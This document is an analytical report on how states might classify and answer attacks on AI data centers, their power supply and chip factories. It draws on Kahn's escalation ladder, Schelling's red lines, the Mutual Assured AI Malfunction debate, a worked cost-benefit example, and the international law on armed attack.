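# How states would classify and answer attacks on AI data centers, their power supply and chip factories

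## Targets, escalation ladders and red lines

AI infrastructure consists of the data centers that train and run AI models, the power and cooling they need, and the factories that make their chips. It is expensive, slow to replace and hard to hide, and states increasingly depend on it for economic and military strength, so their rivals have a reason to attack it. The 2025 thesis of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is that rival states will keep one another from dominating AI by threatening this kind of sabotage. In 2026, Iran, Russia and Ukraine all struck data centers during wars.

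A state whose AI infrastructure fails has to determine the cause before it can choose a response. A power transformer may burn out because of age, a botched spying operation or deliberate sabotage, and the government's options differ greatly in each case. Since the 1960s strategists have used two ideas to think about such choices, the escalation ladder and the red line. Both grew out of the nuclear standoff between the United States and the Soviet Union, and neither fits AI infrastructure neatly.

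### Three targets and four means

An AI data center is a warehouse full of specialized chips. A company trains a model by running many thousands of these chips together for weeks or months, and similar chips then answer users' requests. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, which tracks these sites through satellite images and permits, reports that they use as much power as small cities and that the largest go from empty land to operation in under two years. For sites of about a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives Epoch's range as just over a year to about 3.6 years.

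Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the typical cost of a data center at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which computing hardware accounts for $30 billion. How fast a victim recovers from an attack therefore depends heavily on whether it can replace the chips. Connor Martin, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, writes that Russia will struggle to replace the American-designed chips in the supercomputers of the Russian internet company Yandex. Martin also reports that two of the three Yandex sites that Ukrainian drones hit in October 2026 handled ordinary cloud services as well as AI, and that Russians across the country had trouble sending email, making payments and finding their way around.

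A data center needs both power and cooling to run, because its chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat and must shut down if that heat isn't removed. The hardest part to replace is often the large power transformer, which lowers the voltage from long-distance lines to a level a building can use. *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Wood Mackenzie, an energy research firm, found an average wait of 128 weeks from order to delivery, and 144 weeks for the largest units. The wait can be longer than the time it takes to build the data center.

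Households depend on the same supply of transformers as data centers. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University expect American supplies to fall well behind demand as early as 2027, with acute shortages possible by 2030. When transformers run short, utilities have to outbid other buyers, including wealthy data center developers, and ordinary customers will pay more for less reliable power, lead author Yury Dvorkin told Trapnell (2026) in *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock*. *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion* (Tuddenham, 2026) reports that data centers could account for up to two-thirds of the gap and that a trade disruption would push the shortfall to 25%. An attack meant only to slow an AI company could therefore make other buyers wait longer for transformers.

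Chip factories are the slowest target to show an effect, because sabotage there reduces the number of chips that companies can install months or years later, whereas sabotage at a data center stops work immediately. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* lists expanding chip factories and building new data centers among the long projects that further growth in AI computing depends on. An advanced factory takes several years to build and bring to full output. It also has customers in many countries, including makers of phones and ordinary computers, so damage there would hurt companies well beyond the target state, possibly including the attacker's own.

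A hostile state can act against these targets in four broad ways. Spying copies information or gains hidden access without breaking anything. Covert sabotage does damage through software or human agents while the state behind it hides or denies its role. An open cyberattack disrupts or damages a system through a network, and the attacker makes little effort to hide. A physical strike uses drones, missiles, bombs or troops. Spying and sabotage are the hardest to tell apart, because an intruder who can read a control system can often also disrupt it. Security officials use the term prepositioning when a state gains such access to cause disruption later. Until that disruption begins, it looks like spying to the victim.

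### Kahn's ladder

An escalation ladder is an ordered list of hostile steps, from mild to extreme. Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, set out the best-known one in *On Escalation* (1965). In 1960, as Prospect's *Imagining Armageddon* recounts, Kahn still wrote as though escalation would probably run out of control rather than proceed one step at a time. Then the superpowers came through the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which suggested that they could manage a nuclear confrontation by stages, at least early on.

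The ladder has 44 rungs in seven groups. Between the groups lie six thresholds, at which the character of the conflict changes sharply.

| Group | Rungs | An example | Threshold above the group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subcrisis maneuvering | 1–3 | Solemn declarations | Don't rock the boat |
| Traditional crises | 4–9 | Covert acts of violence (rung 8) | Nuclear war is unthinkable |
| Intense crises | 10–20 | Large conventional war (rung 12) | No nuclear use |
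| Bizarre crises | 21–25 | Local nuclear war | Central sanctuary (the homeland) |
| Exemplary central attacks | 26–31 | Attacks on property (rung 28) | Central war |
| Military central wars | 32–38 | Attacks on the enemy's weapons | City targeting |
| Civilian central wars | 39–44 | "Spasm" war, with no restraint at all | None |

Kahn's 1965 escalation ladder has no rung for attacks on AI infrastructure, but two rungs come close. Rung 8 covers more or less illegal acts that harass or weaken an opponent, often through clandestine channels. Rung 28 covers limited attacks on costly installations in the enemy's homeland, such as bridges, dams and the gaseous diffusion plants that enriched uranium. These plants were probably the closest equivalent at the time to a frontier data center, because they were enormous, used a lot of electricity and were valuable in a strategic race.

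Herman Kahn's escalation ladder puts harassing acts of violence at rung 8 and exemplary attacks on property at rung 28. Three thresholds lie between them, including the first use of nuclear weapons. An attack that ruins a transformer might therefore belong near the bottom of the ladder if the attacker stayed hidden, but an open, conventional strike on a single data center in peacetime has no obvious place. Kahn gave few rungs to conventional force because he was concerned with nuclear war between two superpowers.

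Strategists also call a threshold of this kind a firebreak, after the strip of cleared ground that stops a forest fire. Kahn took the word from the Pentagon official Alain Enthoven, who described the line between conventional and nuclear weapons as "a recognizable, qualitative distinction". In passages collected by the Hudson Institute, Kahn argues that no other line in war is as clear as this line or has as much custom and emotion behind it. He also warns that states can seldom restore such a convention after someone has broken it.

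For AI infrastructure, the most natural firebreak against escalation is the line between cyber and physical attack. That line is weak because the type of weapon is a poor guide to the harm done. Malicious software can destroy a machine, and a drone can miss its target.

Kahn did not expect crises to climb the escalation ladder rung by rung. In the Hudson Institute's extracts, Kahn calls the ladder a "methodological device" and denies that any path along it is inevitable. In *Wormhole Escalation in the New Nuclear Age*, Hersman (2020) goes much further, arguing that the ladder relied on two doubtful assumptions: that each side would reply in proportion, and that all sides shared one idea of deterrence. Hersman expects some crises to jump suddenly from hostile acts short of open fighting to the strategic level, as if through a wormhole. The main examples are disinformation and cyber operations,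 not attacks on data centers, but Hersman's point that rivals have no common understanding of where newer tactics rank applies directly to such attacks too.

An attacker and its target can rank the same act differently even when the weapon is familiar. In 1995, while bombing Bosnian Serb forces, NATO planners used cruise missiles against an air-defense target simply because the missiles suited the job. Serb leaders saw the first use of these missiles in the campaign as a major escalation. Likewise, an attacker who ruins a data center's cooling system by remote access may place the act on rung 8 of Kahn's ladder, while a government that has staked its security on the model being trained there may place it on rung 28 or consider it something Kahn never listed. Governments may not know how they would rank such an attack until one happens.

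### Why some lines hold

A red line is an act that a state says or implies it will answer with a serious response. The American economist Thomas Schelling gave the standard account of what makes such a line work. His book *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960) starts with the question of how two opponents can settle on a limit when they cannot talk.

Schelling tested this with a map. Each player commanded troops and secretly picked a line, aiming to gain as much ground as possible without a fight. The troops would clash if the two lines overlapped or left much empty ground between them. Most players chose the river (14 of 22 on one side and 14 of 23 on the other), while the others chose many different lines. A road might also have served, but the map had several roads and only one river. Schelling called such a choice a focal point, an answer that each side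 expects the other to expect.

The samples were small and informal, and the players risked nothing. Schelling's stronger evidence comes from war. Germany and the Western Allies did not use poison gas against each other on the battlefield in the Second World War, and Schelling doubts that they could have settled tacitly on any rule except "no gas". A rule that allowed some gas would have raised the questions of how much, where and against whom. In Korea the combatants used no atomic weapons at all, a limit far easier to recognize than one on the weapons' size. A tacit limit therefore has to differ from the alternatives in kind, not just in degree. A clear line deters because both sides can see when someone crosses it, and because neither can be sure of finding another line in time to stop further escalation.

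A ban on all attacks against AI data centers would be fairly simple, unlike a ban on attacks that delay training by more than a week. But even the simple ban would have unclear limits, since one building may hold both bank records and a model in training, and the substation outside may also serve a town.

Another drawback of a clear line is that it tells an opponent how far it can go. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling compares the problem to a child who has been told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with bare feet in the water, then stands up, then wades, and each step differs so little from the last that the parent never finds a moment to object. Strategists call this salami tactics. In *Salami Tactics*, Maass (2021) traces the term to the Hungarian communist leader Mátyás Rákosi, who boasted in the 1940s of cutting away rivals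 slice by slice.

Schelling writes that salami tactics, a series of small encroachments, usually begin with a probe that the intruder can pass off as an accident. The intruder apologizes if the other side objects, and otherwise has set a precedent. Power equipment also fails for innocent reasons, so it suits such a probe. Schelling also observes that landlords who want a tenant gone do better to cut off the water and electricity than to use their fists, because nobody gets hurt on the first day and there is no single moment when the tenant has to respond with violence. He was writing about naval blockades, but the comparison also fits a data center whose power keeps failing.

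States still often leave their red lines vague, partly because nobody can define every case in advance. No government goes to war because a few drunken soldiers have wandered over the border. Sometimes the vagueness is deliberate. In the 1950s President Eisenhower and Secretary of State Dulles announced that the United States might or might not respond to an attack on the small island of Quemoy, depending on whether it looked like part of an assault on Taiwan. Vagueness also spares a government the embarrassment of breaking a promise. But although the United States had never clearly promised to stop the Berlin Wall, enough people expected it to act that, in Schelling's judgment, its inaction did it some harm.

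A vague red line tempts opponents to probe, though it can also deter them. Schelling argues that rivals have less reason to look for loopholes if a state has a reputation for sometimes reacting when it need not. This works only if the rivals know of the reputation and believe it. The Soviet Union pushed step by step in Cuba and misjudged how much the United States would tolerate.

### A failure overnight

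In a hypothetical incident, a transformer outside a large AI campus fails at two in the morning. Cooling stops, a ten-week-old training run collapses, and several thousand nearby homes lose power. The company has saved copies of its progress, so it has lost only days of work, but some of its hardware will not restart and a new transformer may take more than two years to arrive. Engineers then discover that an intruder, probably working for a rival state, has had access to the site's control network for months. Nobody yet knows whether the intruder tampered with the transformer. The government can delay a public response, but its allies and its own armed forces want to know by morning what it thinks has happened.

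The state could call the failure an accident. It could then make repairs, hold an inquiry and claim insurance, but it would have no grounds for acting against anyone abroad. This answer is the easiest to revise later. But if the rival did cause the fault, it has learned that it can do so without a response, which is the precedent a probe is meant to set.

The targeted state could call the affair espionage and treat the fault as a coincidence or a blunder. International law has no general ban on peacetime spying, and governments usually answer it with expulsions, criminal charges against the spies, or sanctions. Lawyers call such unfriendly but lawful replies retorsion. Kahn, who spelled the word "retortions", put them on the low rungs of his escalation ladder.

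The government could instead call it a hostile act short of armed attack, meaning that a state deliberately and unlawfully caused damage, but not enough to justify war. It could then demand compensation and take countermeasures, which are non-forcible acts that would otherwise be unlawful, such as suspending a treaty obligation it owes that state, but it could not lawfully launch air strikes. This response requires attribution, a finding about who did it and whether a state is responsible. Military Strategy Magazine describes Western governments' frustration when Russian moves in Ukraine and Chinese moves in the South China Sea fell below the threshold of Article 5, NATO's promise of collective defense, leaving little or no legal basis for a military response.

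The most serious classification is armed attack. Whether an attack that disables a transformer could ever qualify depends on legal tests of how serious the damage is. If it did, Article 51 of the UN Charter would allow, but not oblige, the victim to use necessary and proportionate force in self-defense and to ask its allies for help. The victim would still have to choose a target, and that choice carries its own danger. Striking a similar facility at least suggests where the retaliation will stop. Schelling warns that if the victim retaliates in a different place and by different means, the other side will find it much harder to tell what limits the victim has in mind, and so to keep within them.

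## Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the proposed ladder for AI sabotage

Kahn's escalation ladder has no rung for an attack on a data center. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed a ladder for such attacks in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025). They expect states to sabotage any rival that seems about to become the only one to have superintelligence, meaning AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that this threat, if governments handle it well, could deter anyone from trying. They named the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which each superpower could still destroy the other after absorbing a nuclear attack.

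MAIM is partly a forecast and partly a recommendation, and early readers had trouble telling the two apart. Wildeford and Delaney complained about this in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (April 2025) and assessed only the forecast. A defender of the MAIM paper, replying under their essay, conceded that the paper could have been clearer. The defender read it as forecasting that states can cripple one another's AI projects and will want to, and as recommending that states keep those projects vulnerable even as technology makes them easier to protect.

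### Why a rival's lead might threaten survival

The argument starts with the possibility that only one state has superhuman AI scientists. That state could invent and field new weapons faster than anyone could answer them. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, mention missile defenses, drones and cyberweapons, and suggest that the state might even escape nuclear deterrence. Its rivals could not rely on a promise of good behavior, because nobody could enforce it afterward. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) uses the word "trampling" for the fear that a state would use such an advantage to undermine another country's survival, and points out that adversaries might accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent that.

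Rivals would also be in danger if the leading state lost control of its AI, so they have reason to fear the project whether it succeeds or fails. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, by the same three authors, asks American readers to imagine the positions reversed, with Beijing ahead and close to an AI that can improve itself.

The fear depends on how fast AI could advance. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the decisive lead to come from an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement and each generation designs the next. If that works, a lead of a few months could become a gap in power that no rival can close.

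Several critics doubt that any lead would be so large. Wildeford and Delaney judged in 2025 that China was only about six months behind the United States and could probably steal a finished model. They also think states could protect their nuclear forces well enough to preserve deterrence. Michael Mazarr, a RAND political scientist, expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and in many small steps. He argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that some fields, such as biology, are too complex for even a hugely intelligent AI to produce gains in proportion to its intelligence. Many of the gains it did produce would probably need years of testing or manufacturing before they gave anyone an advantage.

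Escalation, though, depends at least as much on what governments believe as on who is right, as Mazarr accepts. In 2026, Mazarr judged that neither government yet saw a moment of sudden strategic defeat approaching, and that most Chinese experts saw the competition as gradual, with wide use of AI counting for as much as having the best model. These views are the best available reason to think that nobody is about to act on MAIM, but one alarming breakthrough could change them.

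### Why sabotage might work, and might deter

Hendrycks and Khoja give three reasons to think states can sabotage leading AI projects. The data centers cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that builders cannot easily put them underground. Security at most AI companies is lax enough for a capable intelligence service to get in. Only a few suppliers make the best AI hardware, so a powerful state could hold up deliveries for months or years. A company could fix these weaknesses, but it would lose time and money that its competitors would spend on research.

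If everyone is vulnerable in this way, a state that starts a bid for dominance must expect to lose the project before it pays off. Under MAIM, a rival strikes first to make the project fail, which deterrence theorists call deterrence by denial. Despite the similar name, mutual assured destruction relies on deterrence by punishment, in which a state holds back because it fears retaliation if it attacks. Denial explains why Hendrycks and Khoja say that the saboteur doesn't need to be known, because a state that expects its training runs to keep failing has less reason to start one, whoever is responsible.

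*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) sets MAIM beside an earlier suggestion, made by Baum and colleagues in 2022, that rival AI powers could coexist fairly peacefully if each threatened to retaliate for attacks on its essential AI infrastructure. That threat is meant to protect a country's own data centers, whereas under MAIM a country threatens its rival's. A government could easily make both threats, and its rival would then have to guess which data centers it considered fair targets.

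In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, doubts that sabotage would do enough damage to stop a rival's AI project. Developers watch a training run closely and can go back to an earlier saved copy if something goes wrong. Stuxnet, the malicious software that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of the machines it could have reached. In tabletop exercises that Abecassis had seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects covertly, and both kept going at a slower pace, though he admits that this is a small sample.

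RAND's critique, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), went further and was published the same month as the proposal. Mazarr later summarized its case as being that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. The paper also argued that the threat might not deter even if it were credible, because a state that gives up its program loses about as much as it would if an enemy wrecked it.

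Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without stopping a determined rival. The rival would have to spend heavily on protection and might choose less alarming methods of research. If it ignored repeated warnings, it would reveal its intentions. This is reasonable, but a threat that only slows a rival and exposes its intentions is much weaker than one that makes the project pointless. Abecassis thinks that a state with so much at stake would put up with delays, so the saboteur would have to threaten something bigger, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI. That would be deterrence by punishment, which tends to be less stable.

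### The rungs

The ladder has five steps, from the least to the most severe:

1. Intelligence gathering. Spies find out what a rival is building, where, and how far it has got.
2. Covert sabotage. Insiders or hackers quietly spoil the work, so that the project disappoints and its engineers may blame themselves.
3. Overt cyberattack. The attacker visibly disrupts a data center or its power supply through a network.
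4. Physical attack on data centers. Hendrycks and colleagues think that states would probably not need to go this far.
5. Broader hostilities. The attacker threatens things that have nothing to do with AI, or moves onto the existing ladders of conventional and nuclear conflict.

According to Abecassis, climbing the ladder in this order gives the target chances to back down and lets the attacker find out whether mild measures work before trying harsher ones.

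Delaney later gave a different list in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the debate. It starts with cyberattacks and unattributed sabotage, followed by frequent assassinations of leading researchers, conventional missile strikes, tactical nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure, and nuclear detonations high in the atmosphere that would ruin electronics across a continent. Delaney considers each step much less likely than the one before. Delaney also notes that China does not seem able to strike the United States with long-range missiles in a way that Washington would know was non-nuclear. During the half hour or so that a missile is in flight, the victim might not be able to tell a conventional strike from a high-altitude nuclear detonation, two steps higher on the list.

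The MAIM ladder has nothing like Kahn's thresholds. It ranks acts by how openly and violently the attacker behaves, but a victim is likely to look first at the damage. Covert sabotage is one rung below an open cyberattack, yet sabotage that ruins a billion dollars' worth of chips could seem much worse to the victim than a cyberattack that stops the cooling for an afternoon.

The covert sabotage on the lower rungs is also a poor way to warn a rival. Hendrycks and Khoja say that if all other communication fails, early acts of sabotage will themselves show the rival that it has crossed a line. But the rival will only understand the warning if it realizes that it was sabotaged, and by whom. A fault it can't attribute to anyone can slow its project without warning it of anything.

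### Keeping the ladder steady

Hendrycks and his co-authors do not expect a stable balance to appear by itself. They want governments to tell one another in advance how they would escalate, so that a cyberattack on a training run doesn't look like the start of a general war. They want companies to build large data centers away from cities, where an attack would kill fewer people. They also want states to learn to tell destabilizing projects from acceptable ones, to avoid "maiming datacenters that merely run consumer-facing AI services". Over time, inspections could replace some spying. Hendrycks and Khoja mention checks on where chips are located, and AI systems that could inspect a data center.

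A less obvious recommendation is that states avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation. The logic comes from arms control, where defenses can alarm an opponent as much as weapons. The policy would be hard to justify at home, since a government would have to leave some of its most valuable industrial sites partly open to foreign sabotage.

Hendrycks and his co-authors say that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis points out that this is circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish what it cannot see, and it would need the inspections to see it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can start with what each country's spies already know and develop into verification later. How well deterrence works at the start would depend on how much the spies can see.

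### Seeing what a rival is doing

In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold identifies four obstacles to monitoring a rival's AI progress. Chips, computing power and data centers are the easiest to count, but they are an imperfect guide to progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model built for much less than American companies were spending. Progress may also come in bursts that end before an intelligence agency can report them. Work spread across many laboratories and sites is hard to follow. Finally, the spying itself can cause a crisis, particularly because an agent watching for a dangerous project looks the same as one stealing its secrets.

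Overestimating or underestimating a rival's AI progress could be disastrous. In one of Arnold's examples, American officials see China stockpiling advanced chips, conclude that it is surging ahead and order sabotage, when China was only preparing a national cloud computing service. In another, they miss a new model design and China gets superintelligence first. Since a missed breakthrough could be fatal, a nervous government will tend to act on weak evidence. Its rival knows this and may strike first. RAND researchers also warned of this danger, calling it a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

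Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from racing toward superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They argue that states would then be just as uncertain, with fewer ways of checking. They are right about the source of the uncertainty. But once governments have adopted sabotage as a policy, with plans ready and officials assigned to carry them out, a wrong guess is more likely to lead to an attack. MAIM would make things safer overall only if the talks and inspections were in place before the first serious mistake.

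*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) discusses a similar arrangement under the name "Threat of Sabotage". It lists as open research questions whether an outsider could work out what a data center is doing, for instance by monitoring the local power grid for signs of a training run, and how governments would detect secret projects.

### Drawing a line around AI development

Even a state that could see all of a rival's AI work would have to decide which activities to punish. Hendrycks has proposed intelligence recursion as a red line, such as thousands of AIs doing fully automated research. Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish this from current research in which AI assists people.

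That distinction is difficult to apply because research can become automated gradually. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that the early stages of such a feedback loop may already be visible, given how much AI engineering coding agents now do. A model that becomes better at programming in general also becomes better at AI research, whether or not anyone intended it, and developers can add further abilities after training. Wildeford and Delaney therefore expect the salami tactics that Schelling described, in which no single step is big enough to justify an attack. States could draw a line at many points in AI development, but none is as obvious as the river on Schelling's map.

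The two sides also disagree about how long states would have to respond. Abecassis says a recursion could finish in days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months or years, and that states can move the line earlier if it turns out to be too late.

They also argue that deterrence can work without a precise line. Nobody has brought down the American power grid by cyberattack, they argue, although the United States has never said exactly how much damage would bring a nuclear response. Courts enforce vague words such as "reasonable" every day. Delaney gives a similar example. There is no written rule for exactly what a Russian aircraft must do before a NATO country shoots it down, yet Russia would probably be bolder if it knew there would be no response.

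These examples show that a vague threat can deter, but they apply less well to AI research. A blackout or an aircraft in the wrong airspace is a public event, and both sides know roughly when it has happened. A recursion would take place inside a company's computers, and even the company might not know which day it began. Rivals would be unsure whether the offense had occurred, as well as what the response would be. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) suggests that a state's red lines will also depend on how much its armed forces rely on the AI in question, which outsiders may not know either.

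One way out is to draw the line at something visible, since a data center is much easier to find than an idea. Abecassis suggests drawing it around the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centers, long before anyone has built a dangerous system. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes negotiating such a line instead of announcing it. Under the agreement, countries would halt dangerous advances but keep the AI applications they have, and inspectors would track chips to enforce limits on the size of training runs. But an early line would also restrict a lot of harmless AI, and the countries that stand to gain from it would have to give up those benefits because of a danger they may not believe in.

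### Whether anyone would do it

Leaders who aren't sure that a rival has crossed a red line may hesitate to act. Wildeford and Delaney listed seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence work. Everyone can recognize a nuclear attack, see it coming and tell who launched it. The victim's weapons will survive the attack and get through to their targets, and they do not act by themselves. Both sides understand all this. Wildeford and Delaney concluded that MAIM fails on four of these conditions (a clear line, visibility, attribution and shared understanding) and that the other three are uncertain.

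Hendrycks and Khoja consider the comparison unhelpful because MAIM does not rely on retaliation. The conditions about surviving an attack and striking back therefore don't apply, but shared understanding is still necessary, because a threat can't deter a state that has never heard of it or thinks it is a bluff. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) makes this point with a phrase from the Cuban missile crisis, that there is always someone who doesn't get the word. For MAIM to work, the important people on both sides must already believe in it.

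Wildeford and Delaney also pointed out that governments regarded training an AI as normal and firing missiles at data centers as unacceptable. The wartime strikes on data centers in 2026 have weakened their point about missiles. But none of those strikes was a peacetime attack by one nuclear power on another's AI project, which the upper part of the MAIM ladder involves.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as officials grasp the stakes, and they note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They argue that pursuing dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war", which would make sabotage self-defense. Rehman and his colleagues had called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". The two sides in effect disagree about who the aggressor would be. If a saboteur believed it was defending itself and the victim believed the attack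 was unprovoked, both would feel entitled to escalate.

Delaney estimates the probability of each step in the argument, with China as the saboteur and the United States as the leader. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If it does, Delaney gives a 60% chance that China will act strongly enough to delay American development by at least six months, and if that happens, a 60% chance that the United States will back down. The chance of all three is therefore about 25%. These estimates are one analyst's judgment, but Delaney separates questions that other authors tend to combine. Delaney also notes that China is less likely to act if it expects the United States to fight back.

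### A worked example

A small calculation illustrates that complication. Suppose a state gains B if sabotage delays its rival, which happens with probability s, and loses C if the rival treats the sabotage as an armed attack, which happens with probability p. If the state cares only about the average result, it acts when sB is greater than pC, or equivalently when p is below the break-even value, sB/C.

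The numbers in the table are invented. B is 100 and C is 500 on every rung, so an attacker loses five times as much from being treated as an armed attacker as it gains from a successful delay. The attacker does not know p, so it has a range instead of a single figure.

| Rung | s | sB | Break-even p | Attacker's range for p | pC across the range | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
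| Covert sabotage | 30% | 30 | 6% | 1–10% | 5–50 | Depends on p |
| Overt cyberattack | 50% | 50 | 10% | 5–40% | 25–200 | Depends on p |
| Missile strike | 80% | 80 | 16% | 60–95% | 300–475 | Hold back |

The missile strike is the most likely to work, but it is also the easiest to reject because even the lowest estimate of p is far above the break-even value. On the two lower rungs, the decision depends on which estimate of p the attacker accepts. Covert sabotage has an expected gain of 30. Its expected loss is 25 if p is 5% and 35 if p is 7%, so an adviser would recommend it at the lower estimate and advise against it at the higher one, though no intelligence service could reliably tell the two apart.

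If the attacker raised its chance of success with covert sabotage from 30% to 40%, the break-even value of p would rise only from 6% to 8%. That increase is too small to settle whether to attack, because the attacker's estimates of p differ by a factor of ten. Finding out how the victim classifies attacks would help more with that decision.

For covert sabotage, p is the chance that the victim identifies the attacker, multiplied by the chance that it then decides the act was an armed attack. If the attacker puts the first at 20% and the second at 30%, p is 6%, the break-even value. A leak or a good forensic investigation could double p after the sabotage, when the attacker can no longer call it off.

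The stabilizing measures can also make sabotage more attractive. Siting data centers far from cities should lower p, because a state that has lost no citizens is less likely to call the damage an armed attack. That makes war less likely after any given act of sabotage, but it also lowers the attacker's expected loss. In the example, cutting p for an overt cyberattack from 20% to 8% reduces the expected loss from 100 to 40. This is less than the expected gain of 50, so an attacker that would have held back now goes ahead.

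These results assume modest stakes. If the attacker's leaders believe that the rival's lead threatens their country's survival, B might be 1,000 instead of 100. The break-even value for covert sabotage then rises to 60%, and for a missile strike it passes 100%, so the state would attack even if it were certain that the victim would treat the strike as an armed attack. But C should also be far larger than 500 if it includes nuclear war, and a C of 5,000 restores the original results. Much of the argument over MAIM is about the ratio of B to C, and nobody has measured either.

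A related model explains why leaders might put B so high. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) derives the value V that a nuclear first strike must promise before it is worth launching:

V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons before they can launch, D is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I is a fixed cost. With invented values of 10 for I and 500 for D, the prize has to be worth about 138 to justify a strike when π is 80%, but 2,050 when π is 20%. Attacking a state whose weapons are likely to survive is therefore rarely worthwhile, and both sides can safely wait.

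The paper argues that a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks, offers no such safety. The loser is left with almost nothing, and both sides are ruined if the winner loses control of its AI. The sabotage example assumes that a state loses nothing by waiting. If waiting is dangerous, B must include the losses that the saboteur would avoid by acting, which makes sabotage more tempting.

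### The nuclear risk and the alternatives

The nuclear powers are also the countries most able to build advanced AI, so the top of the ladder matters even if few expect to reach it. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They also expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which lowers the risk of a preventive attack but leaves them unprepared for other dangers. But the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba, and Rendall and colleagues think a state might do so again to avoid a decisive defeat, especially if its rival's AI were clearly improving itself rapidly. An AI race would also add to the tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

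Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe one way MAIM itself could lead to nuclear war. Companies and governments improve their defenses until cyberattacks and covert sabotage no longer work, which leaves a missile strike as the only remaining threat. One state then wrongly concludes that its rival is training its most advanced system in a particular data center, and has to choose between firing and letting its threat lapse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not reject deterrence, since an unrestrained race would also raise the risk of nuclear war. They say they cannot determine which is more dangerous, and nothing published since has settled the question.

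RAND researchers looked for a way to avoid this choice in 2026. Mazarr proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium", in which the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs, monitor each other closely, and keep up their own research so that neither falls far behind. Each would also disperse and protect its AI infrastructure. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, also want the American AI industry to be able to withstand an attack, and draw on the measures that stabilized the nuclear rivalry. In the worked example, resilience lowers s so that sabotage isn't worthwhile, whereas MAIM tries to keep s high to deter states from starting dangerous projects.

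The case for resilience is stronger if leaders see the competition as gradual, as Mazarr believes they do, because a saboteur with modest aims will give up when the easy methods stop working. If leaders instead believe that a rival is about to gain permanent control over them, the same defenses may block the milder forms of sabotage and leave only violent ones. A frightened government would be in the position that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe if its rival's data centers could withstand hackers but not missiles.

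## When sabotage becomes an armed attack in international law

Supporters of MAIM argue that sabotaging a rival's bid for AI dominance would be self-defense, while critics call the threat coercive. The UN Charter, the 1945 treaty that governs when states may use force, offers a way to judge between them and limits how the victim of sabotage may respond. Lawyers classify a hostile act mostly by the harm it does, and its class determines which responses are permitted. No court has yet classified an attack on an AI project, so governments would have to reason from older disputes about rebels, tankers and power stations.

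### From spying to armed attack

The mildest class is espionage. Peacetime spying is not unlawful in itself, but the break-in it requires may be, according to the Tallinn Manual 2.0 (2017), the standard reference on the law of cyber operations. The CCDCOE, a NATO-backed research center in Estonia, convened independent experts to write the first edition after cyberattacks on the country in 2007. The manual is not legally binding, but governments borrow from it heavily when they publish their own views.

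The least serious breach is a violation of sovereignty, a state's authority over its own territory. In its 2026 position paper, Slovenia counts a cyber operation as a violation if it intentionally causes physical damage or injury, stops equipment from working even temporarily, or interferes with the work of government. Slovenia applies this to both private and public equipment, so a company's data center has the same protection as a ministry's.

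Other governments set a higher threshold for calling a cyber operation unlawful. Britain treats sovereignty as a principle that underlies other rules, not as a rule that can itself be breached. In the lecture *International Law and Cyberspace*, Visek (2024), the US State Department's acting legal adviser, restates the US view that a remote operation on another country's computers isn't automatically unlawful, particularly if its effects are negligible. New Zealand said in 2025 that sovereignty does not rule out every unauthorized intrusion. Thailand said the same year that sovereignty applies in full online, as CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks* reports.

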